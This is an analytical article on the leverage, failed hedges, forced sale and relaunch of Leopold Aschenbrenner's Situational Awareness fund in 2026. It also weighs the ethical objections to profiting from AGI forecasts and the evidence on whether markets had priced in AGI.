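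For shares, the approximate rule is to hold a multiple of your capital equal to the expected return, minus the cost of borrowing, divided by the square of the volatility. If a portfolio of AI shares has a volatility of 60% a year, the square is 0.36. Holding 1.6 times your capital then makes sense only if you expect the shares to earn about 58% a year more than the loan costs, and holding four times requires 144%.

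Full Kelly limits risk, though The Free Press described it as seeking the highest possible return with no regard for risk. The fund may well have exceeded that limit. There is no evidence that Aschenbrenner used the Kelly formula, but he had talked about making 100 times his money if markets priced in AGI, and someone who believes that can justify a lot of leverage. The formula bases the size of a bet on the investor's forecast, which may be wrong, so many investors who use it bet half the amount or less. Even with a perfect forecast, a full Kelly investor has about a one in three chance of falling to a third of their starting wealth at some point. The formula also assumes that investors can sell at the market price, and the fund had become too large to do that.

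### Was it ever hedged?

The Free Press called the portfolio "the opposite of a hedge". This criticism differs from Asness's, because a fund with badly chosen short positions can get into trouble even with moderate leverage.

The fund went into the crash with less protection from its puts on chip companies than outsiders thought. Almost all of the puts in its March filing were gone by the end of June. The fund had cut its puts on Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD while buying more Micron and SanDisk. 虎嗅网 was relying on the March filing when it argued, the day after the sale, that the puts had failed to cover the fund's losses.

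Aschenbrenner conceded in the November letter that his hedges had failed. By 晓静's account, he had shorted Micron to offset the risk of holding two other memory companies, SK Hynix and Kioxia, but Micron fell much less than they did. The software and outsourcing companies he had shorted rose 30% to 50%. The Micron short is puzzling because the fund owned a great deal of Micron at the end of June. It may have sold those shares and gone short in July, or shorted Micron through swaps while keeping its shares.

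Jefferies' refusal to take on the fund suggests that the weakness was visible beforehand. But hedging properly would have meant larger bets against chip companies, which would have reduced the 439% gain.

### Was it a bank run?

Aschenbrenner blamed part of the loss on other traders. In the 30 July letter, he compared the episode to a bank run, with "vulnerability begetting more vulnerability". He said the fund had tried to stay within its risk limits, but prices moved too fast and buyers disappeared.

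The comparison with a bank is partly right. A bank can fail because it owes money on demand and can't sell its loans quickly, and the fund had a similar problem with its borrowing and its private investments. But the fund's investors couldn't withdraw their money because it was locked up. The pressure came instead from lenders and from traders betting that the fund would have to sell.

The market's recovery gives a rough idea of how much the run mattered. On 30 July, with the forced seller gone, Micron and SanDisk rose by 15% to 20%, according to 凤凰网's *25岁“AI股神”死于黎明前* (2026). A share that falls from $100 to $65 and then rises 20% reaches $78. So even if the whole rise came from the end of the run, the run would account for only about a third of the fall. Its share was probably smaller, because strong results from Microsoft also lifted AI shares that day.

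Prices rose after the fund sold, partly because traders no longer expected it to sell. If it had held on, they would still have been expecting a sale, and the rally would have been smaller. This weakens 凤凰网's account of a tragedy in which the fund was right and ran out of money one day too soon. AI shares also fell sharply again in October, when the fund was no longer a large forced seller.

### What happened to everyone else

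Citadel's main fund, Wellington, was up about 0.45% in July before the last week and finished the month up 5.9%, mainly because of this purchase, according to 张.

Jane Street lost roughly $15 billion in July, its first losing month in about a decade. Its stake in the fund and bad bets on Asian shares both contributed, but Doherty and colleagues didn't report how much of the loss came from each. The firm had still made more than $40 billion in net trading revenue by mid-August, more than in all of 2025.

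In August the SEC subpoenaed major Wall Street banks for information about the fund's trading (Parmar, Doherty and White, 2026, *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness*). An inquiry like this doesn't mean the SEC suspects the fund of wrongdoing, and it can end without any action. The fund said it expected regulators to look closely at any well-known fund with such large gains and losses, and promised to cooperate.

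### The return to trading

The fund made a new $400 million investment about a week after the sale to Citadel, according to Stanciuc. Hedgeweek reported that the fund returned to public markets in September, so the August investment may have been a private deal.

By the end of September, the fund had a stake of more than $440 million in SharonAI, an Australian neocloud, and smaller positions in several other AI infrastructure companies. SharonAI's shares then fell 58% in October. If the fund kept all its shares, it lost about $255 million, or roughly 2.5% of a $10 billion fund. It also owned call options on Nebius, SanDisk and others, and could have lost everything it paid for them. Nobody outside the fund knows whether it sold in time. The 88.5% gain only covers the period through the end of September.

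Anthropic was expected to be valued at about $1.4 trillion when it went public in November. The listing gave the fund's largest investment a public market price and could make the stake easier to sell or borrow against.

The Financial Times reported that month that Aschenbrenner was talking to banks about borrowing again as part of a possible relaunch, informally called "Situational Awareness 2.0". JPMorgan had withdrawn its lending after the crisis, and the fund was working with a smaller broker, Clear Street. Days after that report, Aschenbrenner told investors in the November 2026 letter that the fund had suspended short selling as well as borrowing. But he expects to short again one day and may borrow again at lower levels, Dina reported.

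He summed up the new policy as "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never". Without loans or short positions, the fund can't face another margin call like those in July. But about half of the fund is in Anthropic, so it would still lose about a quarter of its value if Anthropic's shares halved in price.

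## What are the objections to profiting from AGI, and has the fund influenced other investors?

Aschenbrenner warned in his essay "Situational Awareness" that superintelligence could lead to mass death, yet his fund earns more the faster AI companies grow. Some people who share his fears think this gives him a reason to favour speed over safety. Others object to the essay, which urged the United States to stay ahead of China and came out around the time he launched an investment firm that stood to profit from the effort.

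### What the essay asked governments to do

In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner argued that a country one to three years ahead in superintelligence could defeat any rival, even one with nuclear weapons. He compared this to the 1991 Gulf War, when a US-led coalition, with technology decades ahead of Iraq's, lost 292 soldiers and killed tens of thousands. He thought China could still catch up, because it builds power plants much faster than the US and could steal the algorithms it lacked from poorly guarded American labs.

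He therefore wanted the labs to tighten their security at once and to build their largest data centres in the US, not in "dictatorships that offer easy money". He expected the government to eventually direct the work through partnerships with the labs, an effort he called The Project.

Aschenbrenner wanted the US lead to allow time for safety work. He wrote that with a two-month lead, the US would have to race through the most dangerous period without stopping, while a two-year lead would let it pause for six months or move much of its computing power to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. He called an early safety treaty "fanciful" because either side could gain so much by secretly breaking it. But once the US was clearly going to win, he wanted it to offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return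 for safety rules and limits on new weapons.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, discussed a draft of his critique with Aschenbrenner and found their views closer than he had thought. In *The Leopold Model Analysis and Reactions* (2024), he explained that Aschenbrenner wants a large lead because he thinks a close race would almost certainly end badly. Mowshowitz agreed with him about security at the labs, but thought alignment was harder and cooperation with China less hopeless than Aschenbrenner believed.

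He also pointed out that the plan works only in a narrow range of cases, where alignment is hard enough to need the extra two years of US lead but easy enough to solve within them. If alignment turns out to be easy, the US will have taken on the risks of a race for nothing.

Better security may also preserve less of the American lead than Aschenbrenner's essay assumed. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* argues that his mistaken forecast about open-source models affects his whole geopolitical case. If China can download a model nearly as good as the best American one, it has less need to steal the best one.

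### Does the fund give him a reason to favour speed?

Suppose a lab can release a model now or spend six more months testing it. A shareholder gains from the early release and loses at most the value of the shares if the model causes a disaster. Everyone else bears the rest of the harm. So even a shareholder who takes the danger seriously has a financial reason to accept more risk than is good for the public.

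This is true of anyone who owns shares in an AI company, but few have Aschenbrenner's access. Goldman reported in 2025 that he was talking privately with policymakers and technology executives.

Aschenbrenner's defenders can point to his refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, which cost him equity worth close to $1 million. Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*, praised him for standing up for his beliefs "even at great personal cost". The refusal is good evidence of his character in 2024, but he has much more at stake now. If the adviser and people connected to it still own about 4% of the fund, their share is worth around $400 million, excluding any fees.

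Aschenbrenner started the firm partly so he could speak freely about the labs. The fund now has about half its money in Anthropic, which gives it a financial reason to avoid criticizing at least that lab.

A second defence is that the profits could pay for safety research, which depends on a small number of donors. Aschenbrenner co-founded Columbia's chapter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members think earning a lot of money to give it away is admirable. But no published account of the fund mentions any gifts to safety research from its profits, or a pledge to make them. Most of the profits belong to the outside investors anyway.

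A former strategist in that movement told Goldman that giving wouldn't settle the matter, because a fund of this size is "meaningfully providing capital" to AI. This objection is weak for most of what the fund has held. When the fund buys Micron shares on the stock market, the money goes to the seller, and Micron benefits only if the purchase raises its share price and makes later fundraising cheaper. The objection is stronger for start-ups such as MatX and Fluidstack, which can spend what investors put in. It also applies to Anthropic if the fund bought its shares from the company rather than from an earlier investor.

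### Did he stoke a race and then sell it?

Several of Aschenbrenner's former OpenAI colleagues told Goldman that they, or people they knew, disapproved of his using the essay to raise money. One said that many people agree with his arguments but dislike "stoking the U.S.-China race". Another thought he either had stopped worrying about existential risk or was being disingenuous. A former OpenAI governance researcher said some people in AI safety "basically think he sold out".

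Aschenbrenner argued in "Situational Awareness" that the AGI race is dangerous, will happen anyway, and is safest with the US well ahead. Someone can sincerely believe this, and be wrong, without being indifferent or dishonest. The essay has far too much about slowing down at critical moments to fit the view that he no longer cares about the risk.

The charge of stoking a race is harder to answer, because a race depends partly on what each side expects of the other. If officials in Washington read that China will make an all-out effort, they may begin one, and China may respond. Aschenbrenner assumed that both governments would see the importance of AGI without his help, as its effects became obvious. If so, the essay at most made the race start sooner. But he wrote it to make people act sooner, so he can't also say that it made no difference.

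Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, worried more about Aschenbrenner's readers than his motives. He told Goldman that people who want to speed up AI at all costs would use the essay even if Aschenbrenner disagreed with them. Later events fit this worry. In November 2025, as Dubach noted, the Trump administration authorized the sale of 70,000 advanced Nvidia chips to companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, although the essay had argued against building AI in the Gulf. There is no evidence that the essay influenced the decision, but the government was willing to build quickly without the restrictions Aschenbrenner wanted.

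The sale also lets a fund with shares in memory companies profit from a policy its founder opposes, because those companies earn the same from a server in Abu Dhabi as from one in Texas.

Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, defended the fund to Goldman as a "theory of change". He meant that Aschenbrenner can reach people in finance who would ignore an essay by risking money on his forecast. That seems to have worked. But Douglas is a friend and former roommate of Aschenbrenner's, and Anthropic is now the fund's largest investment. His defence also explains why people listen to Aschenbrenner, but doesn't answer the objection that Aschenbrenner's message makes a race more likely.

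### Does he profit from being believed?

An investor who owns chip shares gains if other people become convinced that AGI is near, whether or not it is. The usual reply is that investors also lose money when they are wrong. Aschenbrenner has almost all of his net worth in the fund, according to a spokesperson, so being wrong about AI would cost him most of his money, whereas a commentator would lose some reputation.

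This is a good reason to think he believes what he writes. It is a weaker reason to think he is right, because investment returns depend on what other investors believe before the forecast is tested. Someone who buys early, persuades others and sells before the forecast fails can still make a fortune. The fund also lost two thirds of its value in July 2026, although none of its AI forecasts had failed. A manager who takes a share of the profits also earns more in a good year than in an average one, but doesn't usually pay investors back after a bad one.

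The November 2026 letter illustrates the problem. Aschenbrenner predicted in it that a few AI labs would take most of the profits from AI, days after Anthropic went public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion (Lutz, 2026, *A 25-year-old AI investor lost $30 billion betting on AI*). The fund's stake in Anthropic is roughly $5 billion, so each 10% rise in the shares is worth about $500 million to the fund. However, he addressed the letter to his own investors, who are entitled to know his reasoning, and Dina reported that it was a stock analyst who posted the whole document online.

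### The marriage and the Anthropic stake

Aschenbrenner is married to Avital Balwit, chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They met at the FTX Future Fund, where both worked in 2022. A spokesperson for Situational Awareness confirmed to Goldman in 2025 that they were engaged. They planned to marry in Carmel, California, the weekend after the sale to Citadel.

A chief executive's chief of staff may well know about revenue, new models or fundraising before the public does. US law forbids trading on important confidential information passed on in breach of a duty, but it doesn't stop a fund from owning shares in a company that employs the fund founder's wife. None of the reporting on the couple alleges that Balwit shared confidential information with the fund, or that the fund traded on any.

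Investment firms usually handle a tie like this by requiring a compliance officer to approve trades in the company, or by keeping the person with the tie out of those decisions. Companies can keep an employee away from dealings with a relative's firm. Neither the fund nor Anthropic has said publicly which of these steps, if any, it takes, and neither responded to Fortune's request for comment for Roytburg's article on the wedding. Firms rarely publish such rules, so safeguards may exist, but outsiders can't judge how good they are. The fund hired a new chief compliance officer this year, though the reports of her appointment don't connect it to Anthropic.

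### Investors who followed the fund

By July 2026 Aschenbrenner had a large following among investors. *Das nächste KI-Wunderkind* (Pucker, 2026), a profile published in the Austrian magazine Trend a week before the sale to Citadel, described a personality cult on Wall Street and investors around the world who tracked his holdings. *15岁上哥大，24岁握200亿美金* (胡, 2026), a Chinese account of the crash, reported that online investors treated each increase in one of his positions as a signal to buy.

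Copying Aschenbrenner's trades from the fund's 13F filings was a poor strategy because the filings were out of date when they appeared. The March 2026 filing, available in mid-May, showed large bets against chip companies, but the fund had mostly dropped those bets by the end of June. By the time the next filing came out in mid-August, the fund had sold most of the shares listed in it.

Professional investors could make the "Leopold trade", buying data-centre suppliers and shorting software companies, without waiting for filings. The fund's own shorts included Salesforce and Intuit, according to The Free Press' *How to Lose 35 Billion*.

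There is one specific report of Aschenbrenner's influence on another professional, in Goldman's profile. During the DeepSeek sell-off of January 2025, a major technology fund reportedly decided not to sell because an analyst there said, "Leopold says it's fine". This was a single decision, and the fund might have held on anyway.

### Did the fund move prices or ride a trend?

For most of its life the fund was too small to have caused the AI boom. In October 2025 it managed about $1.5 billion, around 1% of the essay's estimate of global AI investment in 2024. Some of its best early results also had obvious outside causes. Intel's shares rose in the summer of 2025 after the US government invested in the company, and Nvidia later bought a $5 billion stake.

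The fund could have had more effect on the share prices of small companies, where a purchase of a few hundred million dollars is large compared with normal trading, and its followers could have added to that effect. To measure the followers' effect, a researcher would have to compare the share prices of companies in each new filing with those of similar companies the fund didn't own, in the days after the filing came out.

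The evidence that the fund moved prices is much stronger for July 2026, when it was far larger and had to sell. Intel's shares fell unexpectedly after its results on 23 July, and people familiar with the matter later identified Aschenbrenner as the seller, according to 胡. The rebound in Micron and SanDisk on the day of the sale to Citadel also suggests that the fund moved prices.

Other funds with similar investments suffered too. Asian funds that buy some shares and short others had lost 18.6% on average in July by the 28th, possibly their worst month on record, according to Goldman Sachs figures that 胡 cited. The Economist Writing Every Day blog post *Boy Wonder Leopold Aschenbrenner Blows Up His $45 Billion Situational Awareness* noted that investors sold data-centre suppliers and bought software companies at the same time. That is what would happen if many funds were getting out of the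 Leopold trade at once.

It would also happen if investors lost confidence in AI spending. Many of the funds that lost money had probably reached Aschenbrenner's conclusions independently. His ideas were common inside the AI labs before he published them. The July figures show that many investors had made similar bets, but not how many got the idea from him.

### Had markets priced in AGI?

Aschenbrenner justified the fund by arguing that investors had not yet taken AGI seriously. Share prices are a poor test of that claim because AGI could make companies much more profitable but could also ruin many of them, and higher interest rates would make distant profits worth less today.

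The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed a better test in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2023). People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. Either belief should push up real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. The standard formula is

r = ρ + γg

where r is the real interest rate, g is the expected growth in consumption, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar becomes less valuable as people get richer. The remaining term, ρ, is impatience, including the yearly chance of a catastrophe that ends everything.

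With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, expected growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%. Growth of 10%, the low end of what Aschenbrenner has predicted, gives 11%. Even a one in five chance of 10% growth would raise the rate to about 4.6%, and a 2% yearly risk of extinction would add another two percentage points. The formula tends to give rates that are too high even in ordinary times, so it is more useful to check whether rates are unusually high for the period. In early 2023, long-term real rates in the US were below 2%. Chow and colleagues concluded that markets did not expect AI to transform the economy in the next few decades.

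This supports Aschenbrenner's claim that markets had not priced in AGI, at least as of a year before he made it. It doesn't show that prices were wrong, because investors may have had good reasons to doubt that AGI was near. So far the economy has fit their view better than his. According to figures in Lutz's article, US growth is on track for about 3% in 2026, unemployment was 4.1% in October, and workers who use AI said in August that it saves them about 2% of their time.

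A more recent study, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, makes the picture less clear. It looked at US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks, but they should have risen if each release had convinced investors that explosive growth was coming. Investors may have lowered their growth expectations, or they may have decided that extreme outcomes, including extinction, were less likely. The sample is small, and other news also moves bond yields.

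The fund's profits don't settle the question either, because it could have made them without markets pricing in AGI. Analysts had badly underestimated Nvidia's 2025 revenue. Investors who had made the same mistake would have had to pay more for the suppliers' shares even if they thought AGI was decades away.
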